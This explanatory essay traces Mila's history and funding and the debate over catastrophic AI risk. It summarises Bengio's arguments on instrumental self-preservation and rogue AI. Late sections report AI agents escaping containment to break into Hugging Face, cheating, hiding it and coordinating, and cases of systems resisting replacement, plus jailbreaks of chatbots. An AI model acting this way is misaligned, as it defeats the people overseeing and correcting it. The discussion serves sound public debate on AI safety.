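# Mila and catastrophic AI risk since 2023

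## Mila before 2023

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a nonprofit research centre in Montréal. It works on machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and specialises in deep learning, which does this with neural networks of many layers. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. He was Mila's scientific director for years. In 2023 Bengio began to argue in public that advanced AI could escape human control or help people do mass harm. By then Mila had about a hundred professors, more than a thousand students and researchers, and large commitments from two governments. Whether the whole institute could take up his concerns depends on how it came about, who paid for it and whose work it could direct.

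### From laboratory to nonprofit

Bengio set up a research laboratory at the Université de Montréal in 1993, and for more than two decades Mila was a university group. *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), a grant page by the American funder Open Philanthropy, describes MILA (then written in capitals) when it was still a machine learning group at the university under Bengio and six other professors, with Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University as associate members. That year, according to Mila's own history, the two universities joined forces, with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal as close partners.

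Mila also became a separate legal entity. A Québec government decree of March 2019 identifies it as a nonprofit corporation under federal law, created by the Université de Montréal and the steering committee for Québec's AI cluster, which advised the province on developing the sector (*Gazette officielle du Québec*, 2019). Mila (2018) dates the change to July 2017, but a later release, Mila (2021), dates it to 2018. The difference may only reflect the time between incorporation and the start of operations.

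Pierre Boivin, head of the investment firm Claridge and former co-chair of the steering committee, chaired the corporation's board of 12 business and university leaders. The board appointed Bengio as scientific director and Valérie Pisano as president and chief executive, which made her responsible to the board for running the organisation.

Mila's stated mission was to be "a global pole for scientific advances" that would inspire innovation and the progress of AI for the benefit of all. In 2018 it listed four tasks within this mission: training, academic research, technology transfer to companies, and socially responsible development. Its later documents list talent, research, "adoption" (getting companies and public bodies to use AI) and social influence. *Un pôle mondial d'intelligence artificielle au Québec* (2021), a brief to the provincial government, shows most clearly what this meant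 in practice. In it, Mila asked for centres of excellence in health and the environment, a programme to bring AI into smaller firms, and more computing power. Under social influence, Mila included privacy, social justice, human rights, and the ethics and governance of AI. Its concern with ethics dates back at least to the 2018 Montréal Declaration on the responsible development of AI.

Mila grew quickly. The figures below come from its 2018 announcement, its 2021 brief, and two of its annual reports, *Impact Report 2020-21* and *Impact Report 2021-22*.

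| | Professors | Students and researchers | Industrial partners | Mila's own employees | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 220 | 19 | – | – |
| 2021 | 87 | over 800 | 84 | 71 | C$22.9 million |
| 2022 | 101 | over 1,000 | 105 | 105 | C$31.1 million |

The 2018 row is not quite comparable with the others because its count of 20 probably left out some of the more loosely affiliated members. Mila said in November 2021 that its faculty had tripled since 2018, which implies a starting figure nearer 29. Not all of the newcomers were deep learning specialists. More than 35 of the professors worked at the intersection of AI with health and the life sciences, a field that Mila called a top priority.

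### Who paid

Governments made the large commitments. In June 2018 Québec published a strategy for its AI sector, along with a pledge of up to C$80 million for Mila over five years. The province wanted economic development as well as research. When Mila opened its new premises in the Mile-Ex district, it described itself as implementing the provincial strategy and presented the building as a research centre for Québec's economic development (Mila 2019). The decree of March 2019 authorised up to C$32.5 million for the fiscal year 2018–19, for Mila's operations and for the development of the AI cluster. It is unclear whether that money was part of the C$80 million. If Québec had paid the whole pledge in equal annual parts, it would have come to C$16 million a year, or about 70 percent of Mila's revenue in 2020–21. The pledge was a ceiling, so this is only a rough guide to how much Mila depended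 on the province.

Mila received federal money through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which began in 2017 with C$125 million. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, leads the strategy and supports three institutes through it: Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Mila's share was C$44 million, for its activities and for research chairs to recruit and keep professors. The number of these Canada CIFAR AI Chairs at Mila rose from 12 in 2018 to 48 in 2021, which was 44 percent of the national total.

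Ottawa extended the strategy in its April 2021 budget with C$443.8 million, including C$162.2 million to attract and keep academics, The Logic reported. In Mila's breakdown, the largest item was C$185 million for turning AI research into commercial products, and the smallest was C$8.6 million for technical standards. In May 2022, Québec set aside C$217 million for AI over five years in a new research and innovation strategy. About C$125 million of that was for areas Mila counted as its own: university research, training, business adoption, start-ups, and getting companies to take account of AI's effects on society. Québec has continued its funding since, with C$21 million over three years from April 2023 (Gouvernement du Québec, 2023) and a further C$36 million grant that BetaKit reported.

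In 2016, before Mila became a nonprofit, Google gave $3.36 million to a team of professors led by Bengio. *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the grant as part of a wider pattern in which technology companies built ties with universities to secure a place in the field. Mila later set up a programme for such ties. Companies that signed a formal agreement with the institute got help with recruiting, early knowledge of research, access to events and, in some cases, work space in the building. Mila also had a team of applied scientists who built systems for companies and had completed 112 projects by 2021. Thirty-five percent of the 547 peer-reviewed articles that Mila's researchers published between April 2021 and March 2022 had a co-author from a company.

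### Who employs the professors

The evidence, though indirect, consistently indicates that Mila's professors were employed by universities and not by Mila. When Mila announced new members, it gave each one's university post, such as David Rolnick's assistant professorship at McGill's School of Computer Science and Golnoosh Farnadi's at HEC Montréal. In its annual reports, Mila counted its professors separately from its own employees, whom it described as the people supporting research and operations. The Université de Montréal and McGill also had departments and tenured staff long before Mila existed.

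Mila grants several grades of membership. A core academic member is a university professor with full membership, an associate academic member has a looser tie, and a core industry member usually combines a company post with a university one. Members can change grades. Mila announced that Pascal Vincent, one of the professors who led the old laboratory, had moved from core academic to core industry member. The distinction between academic and industry members is not always clear. Precup was a McGill professor, a research lead at Google's DeepMind laboratory in Montréal and a core academic member of Mila at the same time.

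Professors also chose their own subjects. CIFAR describes its chairs as long-term funding for the holders' own research programmes, in fields from drug discovery to autonomous vehicles. Mila listed academic freedom among its published values, and in its 2021 brief it told Québec that AI was a young science that still needed undirected basic research. In the brief, Mila contrasted this research with the work of its applied team, which did directed work on particular projects.

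Mila's management could therefore assign its own staff and applied scientists, choose partners, design training courses, speak in public, and influence which professors joined. It probably also had some leverage through computing power, because it was scarce. In 2021 Mila had about 1.5 graphics processors (the chips that train neural networks) for each researcher, against a target of four. But management had no evident way to make a professor with a university salary and a federal chair work on something else. In the spring of 2022, for example, Rolnick was helping the Montreal Insectarium build sensors that photograph and identify insects, and a change in the scientific director's views would not have obliged him to stop. Bengio could redirect his own group, but to change other research at Mila he had to persuade people, or the institute had to recruit new ones.

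### Five terms

People at Mila have used "AI safety" to mean both preventing disasters and preventing everyday harms. The definitions here separate the two.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity through misuse of AI or loss of control over it. An example is an AI-run attack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks, whether a hostile state ordered it or the system started it without being told to.

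*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a system might copy itself to outside servers and keep running there after its developers have tried to shut it down. This could happen without anyone wanting it to, unlike *misuse*, which is the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm. A terrorist group that used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon would be misusing it, even if the chatbot did exactly what its user asked.

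*Agentic AI* is AI that pursues goals by taking actions on its own over many steps. For example, given a bug report, a coding agent searches the program for the cause, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Agency is relevant to loss of control because the AI's outputs can affect the world without a person reviewing each one first.

*Responsible AI* is work on fairness, privacy, transparency, rights and accountability in AI systems already in use. In Mila's Biasly project, for example, researchers worked on a program that finds racial or gender bias in online text and rewrites the biased sentences. Most of what Mila did under the heading of social influence before 2023 was responsible AI work, including a course on trustworthy AI for its students and a report with the UN's housing agency, UN-Habitat, on how cities use AI.

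### Safety work before 2023

A few people at Mila worked on catastrophic risk in those years. David Krueger, then one of Bengio's graduate students and since 2024 a professor there, reportedly ran AI safety meetings at the institute. The source is weak, an unsigned comment in an online discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*. The commenter also credited Krueger with a significant part in raising Bengio's interest. Another participant had found Bengio "pretty dismissive" of the issue three years earlier and attributed the change to a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Both accounts may be true. Neither writer speaks for Bengio, but both indicate that his view had changed by 2017.

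The grant they were discussing is much better documented. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for technical research at Mila on potential risks from advanced AI. The funder classed this area among global catastrophic risks, so "AI safety" here had the narrower meaning. Bengio and co-investigators at the Université de Montréal were to receive $1.6 million, and Pineau and Precup at McGill $800,000. Bengio had said he could productively use at most an extra $400,000 a year for safety research, and Pineau and Precup had estimated $200,000 a year. Open Philanthropy granted both sums in full. Its staff thought that Mila was already fairly well funded and had limited use for more.

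Bengio had presented several research directions, but Open Philanthropy wanted the grant to leave him free to take up whichever safety projects later looked most promising, and his students free to explore their own ideas. Some of its technical advisers had reservations about parts of his proposal. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, partly because it regarded disagreement as normal in so new a field and partly because it cared as much about drawing researchers into AI safety as about results. Many of the most talented machine learning researchers passed through Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies, so a safety project there could interest some of them in the subject. Open Philanthropy was due to decide on renewal in 2020, and would probably not renew if Bengio had by then spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising.

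The grant was small compared with Mila's other income. It came to $600,000 a year, or about C$750,000 at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for another Mila grant, less than a twentieth of what Québec's pledge would have yielded annually. It also went to three named professors and their collaborators, so it is weak evidence of the priorities of the institute as a whole. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $2 million over two years to Mila for AI safety research, and C$295,900 for a project on whether AI systems could be conscious and whether they could have moral claims on people, a question not closely related to loss of control or misuse.

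## Bengio's case for working on loss of control and misuse

Bengio changed his public position on catastrophic AI risk over a few weeks in the spring of 2023, though he had been interested in the subject for about a decade. Until then he had thought superhuman AI was too distant to prepare for. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Bengio had expected AI to outperform people across a broad range of tasks in 20 to 100 years, but that June he explained in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that he had cut his forecast to between 5 and 20 years.

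### The sequence of 2023

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio signed it and soon afterwards explained why in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* (2023). He wrote that progress had sped up unexpectedly, that ChatGPT had sharpened competition between companies, and that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. At that stage he worried mainly about misuse. He wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and that the likely danger was people using such tools with bad intentions or without understanding the consequences. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present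 choices, because harm to people alive today was more tangible. Mila published extracts in *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* and presented them as its founder's opinion.

By May Bengio was writing mostly about loss of control. Early that month he proposed AI systems that would explain the world without acting in it, the idea behind his later Scientist AI. On 22 May he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, his most systematic version of the argument. On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors signed it. In the FAQ, published on 24 June, he answered 22 questions written in a sceptic's voice.

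On 25 July he made the argument to a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). On 6 December he submitted a shorter paper, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), to a Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In both he gave his title as Mila's founder and scientific director and thanked Pisano, Mila's chief executive, for her feedback. Rolnick commented on the July text. Mila's management therefore knew the case in detail from early on, though commenting on a draft is a much smaller step than reorganising an institute around it.

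In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published a joint version of this case, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science*. Geoffrey Hinton had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Of the paper's 25 authors, only Bengio and Sören Mindermann listed Mila as an affiliation.

### Why a rogue AI is possible

In his May 2023 post, Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He started from two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because the brain is a biological machine. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people because of its hardware. It could copy itself onto many machines, pool what the copies learned, and read far faster than anyone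 can.

Bengio concludes that people could build a superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans across the board) that sets and pursues its own goals, since they already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. He argues that such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. He infers that somebody could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers knew the principles of superintelligence.

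Bengio acknowledged that the second claim more or less follows from his definitions, and the third is only that someone could build such a system. The hypothesis that brains are machines also gives no indication of when researchers will understand them well enough to build an equal. To argue that the danger was urgent and not just possible, Bengio needed premises about timing, how well developers can control what they build, and how people behave.

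### From possible to urgent

Bengio had little evidence on timing beyond expert judgement. He told the Senate in July that human-level AI could plausibly arrive within a few years to a couple of decades, and that he, Hinton and LeCun had all shortened their estimates. Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, while LeCun and Bengio thought systems still lacked aspects of reasoning. Bengio's own research led him to believe that a breakthrough in reasoning could be close. He also pointed to the money going into the problem and to how often progress in the previous decade had beaten expectations. In the FAQ he gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years, which is narrow for a forecast of this kind, but he conceded that it could still take decades and hoped it would.

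His second premise was that nobody knows how to make a capable system reliably do what its developers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Bengio explained it to the senators by comparing it to a contract between companies. The contract cannot cover every circumstance that might arise, so the contractor can follow its letter and defeat its purpose. A contractor may do this even when it understands the purpose, and likewise an AI that understood human wishes better would not necessarily act on them. He also compared AI to corporations. Society wants useful goods from them but gives them the cruder goal of making a profit within the law, and some respond by finding loopholes or lobbying to change the law. More powerful corporations are better at this, so Bengio expected a slight mismatch between an AI's goals and ours to become more harmful as the AI became more capable.

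Bengio's evidence in 2023 came mostly from chatbots. Within months of ChatGPT's release, users had found prompts that got around its restrictions. By December he could add that researchers had stripped the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, and had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question. These cases are good reasons to doubt the safeguards of the time. But in each one a person defeated the safeguard on purpose, so they support his fears about misuse more directly than his fears about systems with their own aims.

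Bengio argued that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better at it if nobody switches it off and if it has more resources and more control over its surroundings. Self-preservation can therefore arise as a means to a goal that a person set, even if nobody asked for it. His example was an AI told to fix climate change that designs a virus to kill much of the human population, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions were not clear enough about harm.

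He also described wireheading, a failure named after experiments in which an animal with an electrode in its brain presses a lever for pleasure until it dies of hunger. An AI that learned to supply its own reward might put keeping that reward above all its instructions, and then have reason to stop anyone who might interrupt it. In December he cited theoretical results that this happens when a system trained on rewards is capable enough, but he admitted that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers have not reproduced and studied in a laboratory.

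All of this could happen without a confrontation. Organisations might hand decisions to AI, one after another, because it is cheaper and faster than their staff and because their rivals are doing it. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues described this possibility alongside more dramatic routes, noting that an AI system need not plot to gain influence that people freely give it.

Bengio considered misuse the easiest danger to understand. Once a recipe for a rogue AI is widely available, it takes only one person who wants to destroy humanity and has the means to follow it. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which take huge capital and expertise and destroy one city or region at a time, whereas anyone who can type a sentence can instruct an AI. By July 2023, people without expertise had already coaxed GPT-4 into advising on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and a program called AutoGPT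 had shown how easily a developer could turn a question-answering model into one that acts on the internet by itself. He imagined a later system that ordered DNA from laboratories and hired people who did not know what they were helping to assemble. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough, because even if one developer knew how to build a safe system, someone else might still choose to build an unsafe one.

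Competition makes each of these problems worse. Armies preparing for cyberwar and companies competing for market share may get stronger systems by giving those systems more autonomy. After ChatGPT, the less cautious companies had a commercial advantage.

### Precaution at low probability

Bengio did not claim that catastrophe was likely. Bengio asked readers of the FAQ to estimate it for themselves by putting a probability on each of four statements, on the assumption that governments make no relevant changes to regulation:

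- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A and either B or C happen, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then approximately

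P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. A fairly sceptical reader might give A a 50 percent chance, B and C 20 percent each, and D 90 percent (these numbers are illustrative, not Bengio's). The result is 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.1, or 1.8 percent. The formula treats B and C as independent. If they always happened together because the same carelessness led to both, the figure would fall to 1 percent.

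A poll of this kind cannot settle the matter, because nobody has data for any of the four numbers, and a reader who is confident in D can make the result as small as they like. But it can help two people whose results differ by a factor of a hundred find out whether they disagree about the technology, human malice or our defences.

Bengio also argued that even a small probability of human extinction deserves serious action. He distinguished "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, he held, the sensible response is to study the details. He called his position agnostic prudence. Critics at Mila and elsewhere answered that this draws attention away from harms already happening, and he replied that governments should deal with both, often through the same audits and oversight.

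### What he asked for

Bengio directed most of his requests to governments. In July he asked the senators for binding regulation with independent audits, much more research on safety and governance, and secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. In December he mainly recommended requiring developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before full training and deployment, much as drug companies must before selling a drug. He wanted the regulator to have an off-switch and to decide, instead of a company's chief executive, whether anyone could publish a very powerful model for free download. He also wanted an international treaty supported by a UN agency. Mila could advise on these measures and endorse them, but it had no power to implement them.

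In research, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues listed problems that a university group can work on: how to supervise systems that are good at exploiting gaps in their supervision, how to keep them reliable in new situations, how to read their inner workings, and how to test for dangerous abilities when failing to find one does not prove it is absent. They argued that more computing power alone would not solve these problems, which is encouraging for an institute as short of processors as Mila. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety, and called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They did not direct this call at university institutes, and it would affect Mila mainly through Québec, Ottawa and its industrial partners, who could make such a share a condition of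 their funding.

In July Bengio proposed ethics review boards in academic and industrial laboratories whose algorithms or models could bring rapid advances in AI capabilities. The proposal applied directly to Mila, which specialised in deep learning and plainly had such laboratories. Mila could have set up a board without waiting for a law.

Bengio's proposal for defensive laboratories suited Mila much less. He wanted the laboratories to be highly secure, keep some results classified, answer to several governments and be free of commercial interests. Mila was a nonprofit, but it was also a training institute that worked closely with companies. Bengio later set up a separate nonprofit, LawZero, for his largest project.

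Bengio's argument was compatible with Mila's other work. In the post explaining why he signed the open letter, he called for public money for AI in health and climate research, which he thought private companies neglected and considered far less open to misuse than general systems like GPT-4. In the FAQ he added that society should speed up such uses. Mila professors who continued working on medical imaging or biodiversity after 2023 were therefore doing work that he had asked governments to fund. That health and the environment remained among Mila's priorities is poor evidence that the institute rejected his argument. How much work it added on loss of control and misuse is a better test.

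### "Losing control" in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bengio offered an explanation on 11 September in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, whose authors had goals, and then train it by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers, completed tasks and responses that human raters approve of. After training, the model keeps acting as if it were still being rewarded. It picks actions that would have scored well, which can include cheating, hiding the cheating, and cooperating with other agents whose goals overlap with its own. He added that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness.

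He presented these as hypotheses. The incidents fit them but cannot show how much of the behaviour came from imitation and how much from reward. They also change how well supported the premises of his 2023 argument are, some more than others.

The premise about alignment gained the most support. Agents from one of the best-resourced developers in the world acted against their instructions without any user tricking them into it, which the chatbot evidence of 2023 had not shown. The premise about aims that nobody set also gained support, because the agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks. Escaping was a means to a goal, as Bengio had predicted, but it did not show a drive to survive. For self-preservation, he relied on other cases, in which a system learned that a newer version would replace it.

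Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions and say that they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, 2026). The Hugging Face breach bears on misuse only indirectly, since no malicious person directed it, but an agent that can get through a company's defences unasked could presumably do so on request. The breach also supports his earlier point that a system can be dangerous without surpassing people at everything, though it does little to show when broadly superhuman AI will arrive.

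The breach was not a full loss of control either. According to OpenAI's own incident report, the company moved to contain the agents once it discovered what they had done. When Bengio spoke of "losing control" to the news agency AFP on 15 September, in an interview The Straits Times ran as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he was describing where things were heading. He called the destruction of humanity an extreme case and said that the shutdown of a banking system would also be very serious.

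In 2023 Bengio supported the open letter's call for a six-month pause, but said he did not want to stop AI development altogether. He went further in a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, where he said he wanted companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems. He also said he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier and had been too focused on the good side of his work.

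## Objections from Mila researchers and Québec critics

Seven weeks after Bengio signed the statement on extinction, three Mila professors published a detailed case against it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a vice-president at Google. The professors were Blake Richards, who works on computer science and neuroscience at McGill, and Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, who teach at the Université de Montréal. They thought the extinction argument was weak and the attention it drew was harmful. Québec's social critics started instead by asking who owns AI and whom it serves, while several leaders of Canada's AI industry complained that the warnings were bad for business.

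### The case against making extinction a priority

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues opposed making extinction by a rogue superintelligence a global priority on a level with climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. They accepted that a superintelligent AI might one day emerge and could in principle cause human extinction. They also thought that flawed and fairly stupid AI could kill millions of people by accident, for example if a government connected it to nuclear weapons.

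Richards and colleagues supposed, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence exists, and asked how it could kill everyone. They rejected the common answer that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, as humans have done, arguing that intelligence does not decide such cases. When plants diversified in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. One species can drive another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or altering its environment. Richards and colleagues argued that AI was doing none of these things.

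Richards and colleagues argued that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and want to preserve humans, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran everything it needed, including mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. Richards and colleagues expected automation on that scale to take a long time, because robotics was advancing far more slowly than software, and they thought people could step in at each major stage, or "checkpoint".

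Richards and colleagues argued that people could also block the other routes to catastrophe. AI cannot hunt people, they wrote, and it could kill great numbers of them only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, which governments would first have to build. They considered its carbon emissions tiny compared with those of construction and transport, and noted that people decide how many data centres to build. They acknowledged that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or launching weapons for it. They thought the best preparation for that was to fight existing manipulation through public education and tools like those that catch phishing emails, because speculating about a superintelligence's tactics yields no concrete defence.

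Richards and colleagues rejected the common argument that extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it deserves great effort. They compared it to Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is rational because wrongly disbelieving leads to eternal damnation. People usually weigh a risk by multiplying its harm by its probability. If the harm is infinite, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, so extinction outranks every other problem however unlikely it is. Richards and colleagues thought that nobody really sets priorities this way. An asteroid could also wipe out the species, yet governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because large strikes are rare and other problems are pressing. They argued that researchers who took the AI wager seriously would want to outlaw graphics processors or bomb data centres, yet most researchers who make the argument still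 work in AI.

Richards and colleagues also claimed that, because governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only some of the possible dangers, concern about extinction can crowd out work on known harms such as surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They said that limits on publishing AI models make sense if the fear is an AI that escapes, but can hinder efforts to make systems transparent and prevent monopolies. They also said that a questionnaire asking researchers how their work might contribute to extinction can distract them from asking whether their results are reproducible or their models amplify social biases. In their view, work on known harms does not crowd out work on extinction in the same way.

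Olivier Coutu interviewed the three Mila authors that September to help people in AI safety understand their critics better. According to Coutu (2023), in *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI*, Richards argued that politicians remember only a few items from any meeting and that extinction will always be one of them, taking a place that could have gone to a warning against using biased models in mortgage calculations. Sridhar feared that the open letters would draw people and money away from the broader field, including ethicists, towards a group whose approach she found too mathematical. All three also thought that dire talk about future models made current ones look better than they were, which could tempt companies to use them where they should not.

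The interviews also show that the disagreement is quite narrow. All three encouraged research on extinction, and Richards was glad for the subject to have its own conferences and funders. He would have supported a statement that researchers need to consider extinction from AI, but he rejected the phrase "global priority."

Joelle Pineau of McGill was blunter, calling the conversation about existential risk "unhinged." She sided with LeCun, then her colleague at Meta, who thought the idea of an AI takeover ridiculous. University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty* lists her as a core academic member of Mila who was also vice-president of AI research at Meta until May 2025, and she made these remarks while she held both positions. She was one of the professors who shared Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant for safety research, so she is unlikely to have objected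 to the technical research itself. Meta published powerful models for anyone to download and stood to lose from the restrictions Bengio wanted, and Google had commercial interests too. These interests are a reason to check Pineau's and Agüera y Arcas's claims carefully, but they do not make the claims wrong. Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar made the same case from university posts.

### Bengio's answers

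Bengio did not answer the essay by name in any of his three main texts on the objections. Noema's page for Guillaume Lajoie, one of the essay's authors, dates it 18 July, so the June FAQ can only have anticipated it. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024) came closest to a direct reply, with passages on Pascal's wager and the neglect of present harms.

The point about species does little to weaken Bengio's argument. In the FAQ, he used other hominids and the more than 900 species that have died out in the past 500 years to illustrate how a smarter species can destroy others without meaning to. He took a similar example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety: people are driving gorillas to extinction as a side effect of the pursuit of profit. If the biology is wrong, he loses an illustration, but his premises about alignment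 and self-preservation are unaffected. He agreed with his critics, who cited plants, that intelligence is not decisive. He cited viruses to argue that an AI could be deadly without surpassing people at everything.

The argument from dependence is harder for Bengio to answer. An AI that killed the people who run its power plants would soon stop working. Bengio replied that the dependence might not last. In the FAQ he suggested that an AI could persuade or pay people to act for it until it had designed robots good enough to replace them. In 2024 he argued that this could happen faster if a system as good as the best AI researchers ran as hundreds of thousands of copies without rest. The copies would improve AI further, perhaps reaching superintelligence within months, and accelerate robotics as well. This is a conjecture about speed, and he gave no estimate of how long it would take to automate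 mines and chip factories, which would involve physical construction however capable the AI was. On extinction in the near future, Richards and colleagues have the stronger argument.

Richards and colleagues make a weaker argument when they say that a superintelligence would want to preserve us. It would do so only if it cared about its own survival and planned well for it. A system that cared only about completing a task might destroy the people it depended on, and itself with them. AI's dependence on people also wouldn't stop a human from using it to make a pathogen. Bengio pointed out that an attacker can prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it at once, leaving the defenders to search for a cure while it spreads. Human attackers hold back partly because the disease could infect their own side, but that risk would not deter a rogue AI. Richards and colleagues agreed that misuse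 could kill on a massive scale. In discussing weapons, however, they considered mainly governments that build them and give AI control of them, whereas a terrorist with a laboratory could act without any government's decision.

*Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023), a news report on Canadian industry's reaction to the extinction statement, includes an objection from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere. He argued that such scenarios would require people to give AI access to virtually all of society's most sensitive systems, which he found almost unthinkable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face though nobody had given them access, and the company contained them only after the attack. One company's servers are far less sensitive than the systems Gomez described, and the physical checkpoints in the Noema essay remain, since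 no AI maintains its own power supply. But the breach does weaken the assumption that people will see each step toward catastrophe coming in time.

Bengio's reply to the Pascal's wager objection is reasonable, but it depends on the probability of catastrophe being fairly high. He wrote that he did not need infinite losses because the probabilities are not tiny, and he cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing extinction-level harm. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 400 million lives, which would justify enormous effort under ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. At one chance in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, and many familiar public health problems would come first.

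Sridhar and Richards had already told Coutu why they distrusted such numbers. Sridhar did not consider researchers' pooled guesses reliable data. Richards imagined a paleontologist who wants to know the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur. If she polls her colleagues and publishes their answers with confidence intervals, the result looks like knowledge, though nobody knows the colour. Bengio's own forecasts show what Richards meant. In the FAQ, Bengio gave 5 to 20 years as a 95 percent interval for superhuman AI. In an essay he wrote after his July testimony to the Senate, he gave the same range as a 90 percent interval for human-level AI. By 2024 he conceded that expert polls are not enough to drive policy by themselves, but insisted that they carry some information, as economists' long-term predictions do.

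Richards's dinosaur analogy also weakens his own side's position. A paleontologist who does not know a dinosaur's colour cannot say that red is extremely unlikely, yet Richards and his co-authors called extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". Astronomers and geologists can estimate how often large asteroids strike, but there is no record of superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. If the evidence allows no number at all, it supports precaution somewhat better than it supports giving the risk a low ranking, though it does not show how much precaution is needed.

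Bengio disputed the objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. He argued that nobody ignores future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He also said that publicity about extinction had sped up the political debate on regulating AI, which he thought had done more about present harms than any earlier effort. He cited recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. In 2024 he added that people worried about present harms and people worried about later ones both wanted public oversight, and that their quarrel helped those who opposed it.

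Coutu put a version of the climate analogy to the three professors, who rejected it. Sridhar pointed out that everyone knows the remedy for climate change, which is to emit less, whereas specialists still disagree about whether a pause would make AI safer. Richards compared the state of knowledge about AI to climate science in the 1970s and said that evidence as strong as climate scientists had by 2000 would change his mind. Bengio himself acknowledged in the 2024 post that nobody can model the future of AI as scientists model the future climate. Bengio's observation about politics is more useful, but it is an impression he formed within weeks of the events. Richards and colleagues did not measure the crowding-out they feared either. Comparing bills, grants and hearings on bias or surveillance before and after May 2023 would be one way to measure it.

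Bengio was right that one set of measures can often serve both purposes. The three professors suggested that the two camps jointly petition politicians for audits of AI systems, for interpretable systems, and for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Open publication of models is the main exception. In the FAQ, Bengio proposed keeping the code and parameters of the most powerful general systems out of the public domain. In 2024 he granted that open release might at that point be doing more good than harm. He also admitted that very few organisations could afford to train the most advanced systems and that this would give them immense power, a concern close to his critics' worry about monopoly. He proposed that governments force such companies to accept outside representatives in their governance and give trusted researchers controlled access. These measures would help only if governments were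 willing to impose them.

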